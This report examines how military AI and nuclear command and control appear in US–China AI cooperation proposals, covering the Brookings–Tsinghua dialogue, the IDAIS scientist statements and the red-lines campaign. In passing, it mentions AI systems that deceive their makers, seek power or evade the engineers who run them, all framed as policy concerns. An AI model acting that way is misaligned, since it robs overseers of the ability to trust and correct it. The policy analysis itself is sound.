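# Military AI and Nuclear Command in Proposals for US–China Cooperation on AI

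## Background: cooperation lists, military AI and nuclear command

Military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), especially in the systems that control nuclear weapons, are a recurring topic in proposals for cooperation between the United States and China. The two countries both have nuclear weapons and compete for the lead in AI, but think tanks, universities, groups of scientists and the two governments have tried to identify what the countries could usefully discuss. A cooperation list is a published document that names AI topics on which rival states, or their researchers, could work or talk together.

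Some lists come mainly from defence and foreign-policy specialists, such as former officials, retired officers and arms control scholars. These security lists are written for governments, and their topics are candidates for the agenda of an official meeting. AI researchers from several countries also write scientist consensus documents, which are statements or reports on which they all agree. Their topics are often research problems, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and their intended readers include laboratories and research funders as well as ministries.

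Security-focused lists of topics for cooperation put military AI, autonomous weapons and human control over nuclear launch first. The best-known scientist consensus documents contain little or nothing on these topics. They cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and the danger that people lose the ability to direct it. This seems odd, because many of the scientists involved worry about catastrophe, and a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be one. However, some appeals that AI scientists have signed do mention nuclear command.

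### How rival governments talk

Diplomats distinguish Track I, talks between governments, from Track II, unofficial talks between experts. Track II participants can raise ideas that an official could not, but they cannot commit their governments to them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, cites the US–China discussions that produced a joint statement on human control over nuclear weapons as an example of Track I. Its example of Track II is the Normandy P5 Initiative, which brings together experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

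After a Track I meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout, and the two may differ. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compared the readouts of Xi Jinping's visit to Donald Trump in September 2026. According to the Chinese readout, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI". According to the American readout, they agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with a date for the next exchange and a channel for reporting incidents.

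That channel is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that lowers the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. If an AI system on one side caused a dangerous incident, officials could explain it before the other side drew the wrong conclusion. Such a measure differs from arms control because, as Lonergan points out, it does not restrain what either country builds and has no mechanism for enforcement or verification.

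### The steps of a nuclear decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises everything a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear strike. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines the American version as the people, equipment and systems that let a president make informed nuclear decisions that the forces can carry out. Under its "always/never" rule, the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off by accident or without that order. These requirements conflict because every extra check that prevents an unauthorised launch can also delay an authorised one.

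The walk-through below follows the American system, which has an unusually full public record. Other states' systems differ. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes China's system as much simpler and free of the Cold War hardware that the United States has to retrofit, so China can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan place their arsenals under collective bodies.

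**Sensors.** Infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it fires. Ground stations pass the data to three command centres: the US–Canadian air defence command in Colorado, Strategic Command in Omaha (which runs the nuclear forces), and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars can confirm an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch, according to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King’s Weapons*. Some of this work was automated decades ago. According to Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a missile-warning radar network dating from the 1950s filtered its cluttered returns automatically, and satellites of the 1970s recognised missile plumes by their infrared signature. Machine learning can extend this automation by combining data from many sensors and helping to tell a missile from space debris or a reflection of the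 sun. Participants in workshops held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that AI was already present in parts of nuclear command, mainly in early warning and signal processing.

**Assessment of the warning.** American practice calls for detection by two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the official term, "dual phenomenology". Duty teams then state how confident they are, and a series of conference calls brings in more senior people. Escalation can stop partway through this series. In 1979 a training-tape error at the air defence command led to a threat assessment conference, but the participants did not move to the next level, a missile attack conference.

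Hays argues that a well-designed AI system would make the warning data clearer, giving more people longer to confer. The same system could also pass on a false alarm, particularly if an adversary had tampered with its training data. If one model merges the satellite and radar feeds into a single assessment, officers may believe they have two independent confirmations when they have only one. Hays therefore wants fusion software to preserve the separate satellite and radar indications.

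**Advice and options.** If the threat still looks real, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the most senior military commanders, who describe the attack and explain the possible responses. A missile from Russia could arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in around 15. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that, after all the other steps, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The prepared strike options are in a "black book", which planners simplified after Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense. A former military aide compared the simplified version to a Denny's breakfast menu. Planners can also create a new option during the crisis, but Knight-Boyle notes that they would only have time for a small one and that lawyers would still have to review it.

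Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly in warning and this kind of decision support, and secondarily in targeting, where software would keep generating and re-ranking strike options as new intelligence came in. Hays describes tools that would simulate an adversary's reaction to each American move almost in real time. Hays also warns that predictive software might suggest a pre-emptive strike faster than political leaders could examine the case for one.

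**Authorisation.** Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The president proves his or her identity by reading out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code does not unlock any weapon, contrary to a common belief.

People usually mean this step when they speak of human control over nuclear use. Removing the person would require something like automated retaliatory launch, which researchers at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) listed in 2021 among possible uses of AI. No recognised nuclear power openly wants that. The European Leadership Network (2025) found that China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States seem to agree, at least implicitly, that the decision must rest with people. However, Cortino and Murphy observe that no legal framework binds them to this.

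**Transmission of the order.** The Pentagon command centre converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within about a minute. The message goes out by several routes at once, including satellite links, ground radio and aircraft with long trailing antennas, whose very-low-frequency signals reach submerged submarines. Software already helps to compose these messages once a person has decided. AI could also quickly reroute them around jammed or destroyed links, which Saltini and colleagues think people cannot do fast enough during an attack. The corresponding worry is a false or corrupted order. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, expressly including the validation of messages from command authorities.

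**Launch.** Crews compare the codes in the message with codes they keep in a locked safe. Five crews of two officers share responsibility for a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and they "vote" to launch by turning keys at the same moment. Two crews' votes are enough, so the launch would go ahead even if the other six officers refused. Land-based missiles could leave about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles would be ready in about 15 minutes, but nobody can recall either kind after launch.

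Most American nuclear weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only on an authenticated command. AI might strengthen that authentication or detect anomalies in a weapon's status. But Hays points out that the locks' designers meant them to slow the process so that there is time for a last human check. Software tuned for speed works against that purpose.

### Nuclear command, autonomous weapons and decision support

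Discussions of military AI often conflate nuclear command with two other subjects, but an agreement on one may not cover the others. For example, a state could promise that only a person will launch its nuclear weapons and still field thousands of autonomous drones.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Most of the debate concerns conventional weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons without agreeing on a definition, which would determine which existing weapons a future agreement covers. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that India, Japan and Singapore want to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, while most others think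 selection already includes identification. In another dispute, China and the United States joined Israel and Russia in insisting on keeping the word "lethal" in the description, against a majority that feared a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property.

Decision-support AI sorts intelligence, proposes targets or recommends a course of action, and leaves the decision to a commander. A well-known example is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017 by applying AI to surveillance data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes a concern that the volume of data leaves people too little time and autonomy to assess what the software recommends. In practice, a machine can therefore choose the target even when a human operates the weapon.

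In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on separate resolutions about lethal autonomous weapons and about AI in the military domain more broadly. The United States opposed both. China abstained on the first. Five countries opposed the second and five abstained, but China was in neither group.

The boundary between military AI and nuclear command is weaker technically than diplomatically. Many American command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which specialists call entanglement. According to Hays, the hardened satellites that would carry a nuclear order use most of their capacity for conventional traffic. A tool that a military buys to speed up conventional targeting may therefore inform a nuclear decision, even though nobody chose to put AI into nuclear command. NTI treats autonomous nuclear-weapon systems, a hybrid case, as a field of application separate from NC3.

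### Two meanings of "human control"

In arms control, "human control" means that a person decides on a strike, while in the debate about advanced AI it means that people remain able to direct, correct and stop an AI system. Failure in the second sense is called "loss of control". That phrase is also ambiguous, because the Pentagon has long used it for nuclear weapons that are no longer in authorised hands.

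Humans can lose control over nuclear use while keeping control of an AI system, and vice versa. A simple computer that fires missiles whenever its sensors register a nuclear explosion would do exactly what its makers intended, and they could switch it off whenever they liked. They would not have lost control of it, but no person would decide on the strike. If instead a general-purpose model evaded the engineers who run it at a private company, the president would still hold the codes that authenticate a launch order, and human control over nuclear use would be intact.

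The remedies also differ. A government can promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and keep that promise with codes, keys and two-person rules that have existed for decades. Controlling advanced AI requires research, not just a promise, because the methods for aligning and monitoring such systems are still unreliable.

Official language can blur the distinction between nuclear command and other uses of AI. The Chinese readout of September 2026 includes the sentence "AI must be kept under human control", which Lonergan reads as an echo of the 2024 agreement on the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording is close, but the newer sentence is not limited to nuclear weapons and could cover anything from a missile-warning system to a commercial chatbot.

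In arms control, some definitions of human control are more demanding than others. Most states in the Geneva talks now accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but Bruun and colleagues record a dispute over whether existing law already requires such control. The United States maintains that it does not. According to the Congressional Research Service, American nuclear policy requires a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, which includes both assessing the warning and carrying out the launch. A pledge that covers only the decision is narrower, because a president could satisfy it by choosing, in under ten minutes, from options that software had drawn up in response to a warning that software had assessed.

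## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue: a list drawn up by security specialists

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing run a Track II dialogue on AI in national security. Its American and Chinese members have met since October 2019. Their recommendations to governments concern security and appear in several commentaries, essays and glossaries.

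### How the dialogue works

In the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, said that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race around 2018. AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, had persuaded many people that AI was advancing fast enough to worry about its use in high-risk fields. The two countries communicated little on the subject. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled at the same event that Brookings proposed a dialogue to a former Chinese vice foreign minister after a forum in July 2019. The first round took place that October.

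Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, leads the American team. The Chinese team draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts, not all of whom attend every round. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the dialogue. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, told the webinar that he wants to keep military AI from harming civilians. The members take part unofficially but have ties to their governments. CISS, for example, does research for several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry.

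The teams meet behind closed doors in third countries, and they met online during the pandemic. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). For the first few years they published nothing about the dialogue. Meserole thought that this privacy, together with dinners and side conversations, helped the members trust each other when their governments did not.

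Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole considered these memos among the group's most useful work. If one country believes that its rival does not understand these failures and will field unsafe systems, it has a reason to cut corners too. The memos weakened that reason by giving each team evidence that the other understood these failures.

The group also plays war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, began with short hypothetical cases and later ran full games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. She never specified which country had caused the accident in a scenario, so that the players could discuss an event that neither side would want. Nuclear use came up in the first set of scenarios, and the members were willing to discuss it. The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider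 found that their choices revealed what each feared most.

The group's most tangible product is a glossary. Early on, the members found that they could not tell whether they disagreed about a question or only about a word. Xiao said that they were encouraged by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gives the American experts' definitions, taken where possible from US government publications, and the Chinese experts publish parallel ones. Readers can compare the two sets, but neither team has accepted the other's definitions.

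The first version, from August 2024, mostly covered weapons, autonomy and command. The American entry for "meaningful human control" requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they know enough about the target and the context to judge whether the action is lawful, and that the weapon's design and testing and the operators' training make their control effective. The Americans added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The additions include strategic stability and escalation, as well as "loss of control" over AI systems, as the members by then needed terms for general-purpose AI as well as for weapons.

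### The order of topics

Four publications show what members of the dialogue would put on an official agenda. Graham Webster and Ryan Hass wrote *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* for Brookings in January 2024, two months after Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. In April, Hass, who directs Brookings' China Center, and Kahl wrote *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, also for Brookings. Sisson later proposed a way to rank military dangers in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, and Kahl and two Chinese members, Sun Chenghao and Xiao, added responses. The fourth is the collection of essays that CISS released in June 2026.

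| Publication | Topics, in the order in which they appear |
|---|---|
| Webster and Hass, January 2024 | Military uses; data sharing for work on climate and disease; labels for AI-generated content |
| Hass and Kahl, April 2024 | Military uses; attacks on critical infrastructure and the creation of pathogens; deepfakes and disinformation |
| Sisson, with Kahl, Sun and Xiao | Crises caused by military AI; loss of control and misuse by non-state groups; AI safety research and development goals |
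| Xiao and colleagues, June 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse; the nuclear principle and wider governance; artificial general intelligence; military AI; disinformation |

Military AI leads in the first three. It comes fourth in the Chinese collection, although the essay on it, by Qi Haotian of Peking University, is the longest of the five. Xiao's opening essay singles out cyberattacks and biological misuse. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow, notes in the same collection that the agenda of US–China dialogues on AI has expanded over two years from military AI to the risks of frontier models, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

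The dialogue began with military AI and has since moved some way towards the subjects that concern AI scientists. In Dubai in November 2025, the members worked on a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers and on the meaning of "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They also discussed AI and nuclear weapons. Loss of control and misuse by non-state groups again led the agenda in Munich in February 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

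### What the members ask governments to do

**Nuclear launch.** Webster and Hass wanted the two governments to agree that only humans can make launch decisions, which should never be automated. By April 2024, Hass and Kahl could report that the two teams shared a version of this view, that humans must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle covers only the final decision, not the warnings and advice that inform it.

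Kahl later proposed adding to the existing principle a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other country's NC3. This pledge would restrict what a state does to its rival's arsenal, whereas the existing principle restricts what it does with its own. The pledge would probably be harder to keep, because states conduct cyber operations in secret and a victim may not be able to tell who was responsible.

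The Chinese members have tried to work out what the principle covers. Sun would require that a person stay "in the loop" or "on the loop" in nuclear command. A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches the system and can stop it. Only having a person in the loop would satisfy the principle for the launch decision itself, since a supervisor who merely fails to intervene has not decided anything. Sun also warns that the human role can be reduced to formal approval, and wants states to be able to show that human control is real.

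In the 2026 collection, Sun calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic. He suggests that the two countries divide nuclear systems into decision-making steps, look for the risks in each, and extend the principle to Britain, France and Russia. Qi argues that the separate steps matter because AI enters strategic decisions at many points in a large network of people and machines, so a rule about who controls the nuclear button covers only one of them.

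**Autonomous weapons.** None of the four publications proposes a ban. The two teams agreed that weapons that use AI should comply with international law, especially the rules that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. They also agreed on "appropriate human oversight or control", a phrase that both militaries could probably accept without changing any of their weapons. Qi, for instance, treats the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as an existing restraint.

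Kahl proposes a more specific rule, which would apply only in peacetime. A person would have to authorise any use of a weapon during routine encounters between American and Chinese forces, such as when one side's fighters intercept the other's aircraft or its ships shadow the other's. Because the rule would cover every weapon, nobody would need to settle which ones count as autonomous.

**Testing.** Webster and Hass asked for common expectations about how rigorously each military tests an AI system before fielding it. Kahl suggests that the two countries exchange their testing principles and describe their procedures without handing over code. Sun proposes that militaries log cases in which a system behaves very differently from what its makers expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target, so that analysts could distinguish behavior caused by the model's limits from behavior with outside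 causes. Qi is more cautious and mentions only limited sharing of test practices, perhaps in the future.

The most practical proposals concern signalling in a crisis. Kahl wants advance notice of exercises that involve AI, such as those with drone swarms, and a standard procedure for contacting the other side when a system does something its operators did not intend. Each government would also promise not to use AI to fake the other's communications, and the two would agree on ways to verify a voice or a text message.

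Qi would limit such a channel to establishing whether a dangerous anomaly is real, whether someone has faked it, and whether it is spreading. Its users would not try to resolve the crisis or assign blame. They would exchange the time of the event, the sector affected, how confident they are about the cause, any signs of deception, and the steps taken to contain the problem.

Dong applies the same idea to deepfakes and would give the two governments a few hours to consult before either responds publicly. Her model is the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before, one critical message from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. Dong notes that the hotline gave leaders time more than once, though it settled no Cold War disputes.

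### The case for starting with military AI

The members mainly argue that AI could draw the two countries into a war neither wants. Sisson describes how this might happen in four phases. A crisis begins when an AI system fails or a government uses one provocatively. The system then acts, its action does damage, and the injured state responds. If that state also uses AI systems, its response creates more chances for failure or provocation, which can escalate the crisis further.

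Meserole adds that rivals in an arms race tend to misjudge each other's intentions when they are not talking. Such misjudgments would hurt both countries, so even governments that distrust each other have a reason to prevent them. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, another American member, describes the dialogue as based on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

This argument shows that military AI is dangerous, but not that it is more dangerous than, say, an engineered pandemic. Sisson acknowledges this difficulty. The usual measure of risk multiplies the probability of an event by the seriousness of its effects, and there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of a crisis caused by military AI. Alternatives include counting the scenarios that experts can foresee and starting with the systems closest to deployment. Sun prefers to focus on near-term systems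 while also watching emerging ones, because an immature technology can suddenly come into use. All of these methods rank military dangers against one another, so they cannot establish that military AI as a whole belongs at the top of an agenda.

The members also argue on practical grounds that the two sides can agree on a narrow rule without much trust. Webster and Hass note that both militaries already use AI in autopilots, targeting and intelligence analysis, so a promise to give it up is unrealistic. But a common understanding on launch decisions could be an early success that shows both governments the talks are worth continuing. Meserole hoped such a norm would then spread, as he thinks nuclear non-proliferation norms did after Washington and Moscow first worked them out between themselves.

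Kahl's analysis of verification helps to explain why the members like narrow rules. AI software with military uses can sit in civilian networks as well as military ones, and an outside observer can hardly tell a drone or satellite that runs such software from one that does not. Inspections close enough to find out might expose military secrets. A pledge on nuclear launch avoids this problem only because neither side tries to verify it. The pledge also requires little concession, since no recognised nuclear power openly wants to automate the launch decision. These features make it easy to agree on but limit how much it changes, so its value depends largely on whether harder agreements follow.

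### Security proposals from outside the dialogue

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes what appears to be a separate series of unofficial meetings on similar topics, including one in May 2024. The participants had worked on definitions of autonomous weapons and a voluntary code of conduct for them before they turned to testing. In one exercise, a fault in an algorithm causes one country's weapon to hit another country's aircraft and kill the pilot. The players quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the first country could show how it had built and tested the weapon. This is a good reason to treat testing as part of crisis management.

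The same talks showed that a shared principle can hide substantial disagreement. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. A former American official who was there thought the participant might have been joking, but recalled the exchange as contentious.

Another Track II group, with American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, took nearly two years to agree on 22 practices for testing military AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises them. They include testing under realistic operating conditions and planning to prevent catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command systems. The group also suggested that governments consider standards for investigating serious incidents. These practices are far more detailed than anything on testing in the four Brookings and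 Tsinghua publications, and they show that interest in testing extends beyond that dialogue.

A better-known proposal, *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), has a different emphasis. It called on Biden and Xi to discuss AI in person that autumn. Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, had negotiated nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union, and Graham Allison is a Harvard scholar best known for his study of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Given their backgrounds and the title, a reader would expect proposals about weapons.

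Kissinger and Allison proposed that the American and Chinese presidents each explain how he judged the risks of AI, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. A group of scientists from both countries would advise them, and governments would eventually create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States would also require its companies to test new models for extreme risks before release. Kissinger and Allison ask whether AI could erode nuclear deterrence, but their agenda does not include launch decisions or autonomous weapons.

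Their reasons come from how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles, and it advances too fast for negotiations that last decades. Someone who reasons this way will worry more about the companies' next models than about any particular weapon. Kissinger and Allison applied the method of arms control, in which rivals find shared dangers and limit them, to general-purpose AI. Their example shows that a career in security policy does not by itself lead someone to put military AI at the top of a list.

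### Obstacles and results by July 2026

Hass and Edelman reviewed seven years of the dialogue in a Brookings podcast, *From Geneva* (1 July 2026). The biggest obstacle they described was the wider relationship between the two countries, which intrudes on the talks whatever their subject. Xiao made the same point in 2025, saying that new sanctions made the discussions harder. Hass has found progress "very jagged", with some rounds seeming to achieve nothing before a sudden advance.

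Hass also criticized the only official US–China talks on AI up to that point, held in Geneva in May 2024, as "shambolic" because the two delegations had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. He wanted the governments to settle the agenda before their next meeting, and thought AI-assisted cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure were the most pressing subjects. Edelman added biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups. Neither proposed autonomous weapons or nuclear launch as the next topic for official talks.

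It is hard to say what the dialogue has achieved beyond better understanding among its members. Kahl said in 2025 that Biden and Xi had endorsed one of the group's principles when they agreed on human control over nuclear use. Hass and Kahl had published the principle seven months before that agreement, but this does not prove influence, because both governments could have reached such an obvious principle by themselves. Edelman makes the more modest claim that officials are too busy to discuss one question for a hundred hours, and that a Track II group can do this for them and leave them free to ignore the outcome.

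### How far the brief determined the topics

The most obvious objection to using this dialogue as evidence is that Brookings and CISS convened it to discuss AI and national security, so its members were always likely to find military topics important.

CISS has produced a different agenda with another partner, the Carnegie Endowment. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025) lists two themes for their April 2025 talks: cooperation and competition in AI, and the spread of the technology to developing countries. Brookings has also published a different list. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recommends that official talks concentrate on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI systems, and that the two sides exchange technical practices instead of attempting an arms-control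 deal. The high position of military AI in the early publications is therefore weak evidence that it deserves that position.

However, the members found common ground on nuclear launch, while on autonomous weapons they agreed only on general principles. The brief does not explain these results, since two teams of security specialists could easily have discussed nuclear launch for seven years without agreeing. The dialogue is therefore better evidence of which military topics are tractable than of how important military topics are.

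The dialogue's brief does not explain why the agenda has moved either, since the dialogue is still officially about security. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, September 2026) set out an agenda for the renewed official talks. Its three headings came from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the risks of general-purpose AI. The first was misuse by non-state groups, which Xiao considered the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The agenda omitted nuclear launch and autonomous weapons, but it still addressed accidental escalation by proposing emergency contact points between the two governments, in case one of them mistakes a faulty warning or an unintended cyber operation for an attack.

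## Statements signed by AI scientists: what they say about weapons

AI scientists have their own US–China dialogue, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first meeting in October 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, joined for the second. Bengio, Yao and Hinton all hold the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The group had met five times by mid-2026 and issued a joint statement each time.

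Some signatories of these texts come from diplomacy and foreign policy, and so knew the security agenda well. IDAIS lists Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment.

### Weapons as something AI might help to build

In the first statement, from a meeting near Oxford, the scientists mention weapons in one sentence, warning that advanced AI systems may soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. The full text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories also want governments to "rein in reckless competition" and to ensure "sufficient human control", meaning control over advanced AI systems, but they do not mention armed forces.

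In Beijing in March 2024, the group agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines each in a sentence or two. The scientists did not apply the lines to armed forces, so the right-hand column below is an inference.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | Military use it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | A cyber weapon that spreads by itself |
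| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence unduly | None obvious |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially help "actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | A state's use of AI to design warheads |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out autonomously cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | An autonomous cyber weapon |
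| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | None obvious |

The signatories probably did not mean "actors" to include a government's own weapons laboratory, although the word covers one if read literally. A demand that the United States and China keep AI away from their own warheads would have been the boldest proposal in the statement, and the signatories would probably have said more about it. They also describe the dangers as "misuse and loss of control", which fits a terrorist or a runaway model better than an army following orders.

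The five lines do not cover most of what the security specialists discuss. A drone that picks its own target and a model that misreads a radar return and reports an incoming missile cross none of them. Even a simple computer that launched missiles automatically would be allowed, because it does not copy itself, seek influence, design weapons, hack anything or deceive its makers.

The red line on cyberattacks is the most relevant to nuclear command. An AI system that attacked a rival's early-warning network by itself would arguably cross it, and would also break the pledge against interfering with NC3 that Colin Kahl proposed in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. A military hacker who attacked the same network with AI as an assistant would break Kahl's pledge but not the red line.

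The same statement nevertheless uses nuclear history as a precedent. The scientists wrote that cooperation between researchers and governments during the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe", and that humanity must now coordinate again to avert a catastrophe from a new technology. They present nuclear war as a danger that people once managed together, and do not mention the possibility that the new technology could bring that danger back.

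Nathan Gardels also compares IDAIS to the Pugwash Conferences, meetings of scientists from both Cold War blocs that began in 1957. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, he credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two are alike in method but not in subject, since Pugwash scientists discussed weapons their governments already owned.

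### The later dialogues

The Venice meeting of September 2024 discussed how to enforce the Beijing lines. Developers would have to show their governments that a model will not cross them, and an international body would coordinate the national rules. Two passages that Gardels reproduces come close to discussing military matters. In one, the scientists ask for reports on the integration of AI into critical systems. Such systems could in principle include a missile-warning network, but the scientists list these reports among ways to monitor a model after deployment and give no military example.

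In the other passage, the signatories note that trusted verification methods have allowed states to make agreements despite geopolitical tension. This is the logic of arms control applied to AI development. The signatories want states to be able to check developers' safety tests and, eventually, one another's declarations of large training runs.

The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 concerned AI systems that deceive their makers. IDAIS's summary of the statement lists three requests, none about armed forces: safety checks by developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

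The 2026 London declaration again discussed weapons in the hands of others. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the scientists warned that non-state groups with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They asked states to recognise this common threat and work together to prevent it. The phrase "state-level" implies that states already have such capabilities, and the request concerns their spread.

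These are nearly the same topics that Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, put first for official talks in July 2026. So the two groups have moved closer together, but mostly on misuse by third parties. IDAIS has not taken up the military subjects that the security specialists started with.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Some of the same scientists signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), whose supporting material names nuclear command. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. They launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have since signed. The call's short text urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 and lists dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. Its closest reference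 to military AI is the phrase "national and international security concerns".

In a list of frequently asked questions on the campaign's website, the organisers give examples of possible red lines. The first is a ban on delegating "nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI systems. This ban goes beyond the final decision to launch, because judging whether an attack is under way could also count as a critical decision. The organisers add that the United States and China have already agreed to the principle, which overstates the two countries' 2024 agreement, since it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

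The second example is a ban on weapons "used for killing a human" without meaningful human control and clear human accountability. On its face, this wording leaves out autonomous weapons aimed only at property, the same gap that worried most states in the Geneva talks.

The organisers warn alongside these examples that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line, and that the answers may not reflect the views of every signatory. The questions and answers also now refer to events of 2026, so people who signed at the launch did so before the present version existed. A signature on the *Global Call* is therefore good evidence that someone wants international red lines, but only weak evidence that they want this particular one.

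The organisers sort their examples into bans on how people use AI and bans on how AI systems behave. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a companion post on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, explains the difference. A ban on a use restricts whoever deploys the system, even if the system is capable of the forbidden act. A ban on a behaviour requires the developer to build a system that will not perform the act even when ordered to. The organisers list both nuclear command and autonomous weapons under uses. All five Beijing lines concern what a system does or makes possible, so they are naturally addressed to developers rather than defence ministries.

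Nuclear command is also less prominent than autonomous weapons, the other military example. The OECD post includes lethal autonomous weapons but not nuclear launch. The campaign later held six workshops in five countries, and the *Global Call* organisers report that the same six risks came up at every one. These included autonomous weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and help with weapons of mass destruction, but not nuclear command.

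### An appeal that AI scientists helped to draft

Ten days before the campaign's launch, a group meeting in Rome issued a document that reveals more about what particular scientists think. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (Benanti, Bengio, Belisario and colleagues, 2025) presents eleven principles to the Pope and world leaders. One holds that AI must never make life-or-death decisions, and lists military conflict first among the settings where this applies. Another would forbid governments and companies to turn AI into a weapon for domination or illegal wars of aggression. The appeal also calls for a binding treaty and an oversight body with enforcement powers.

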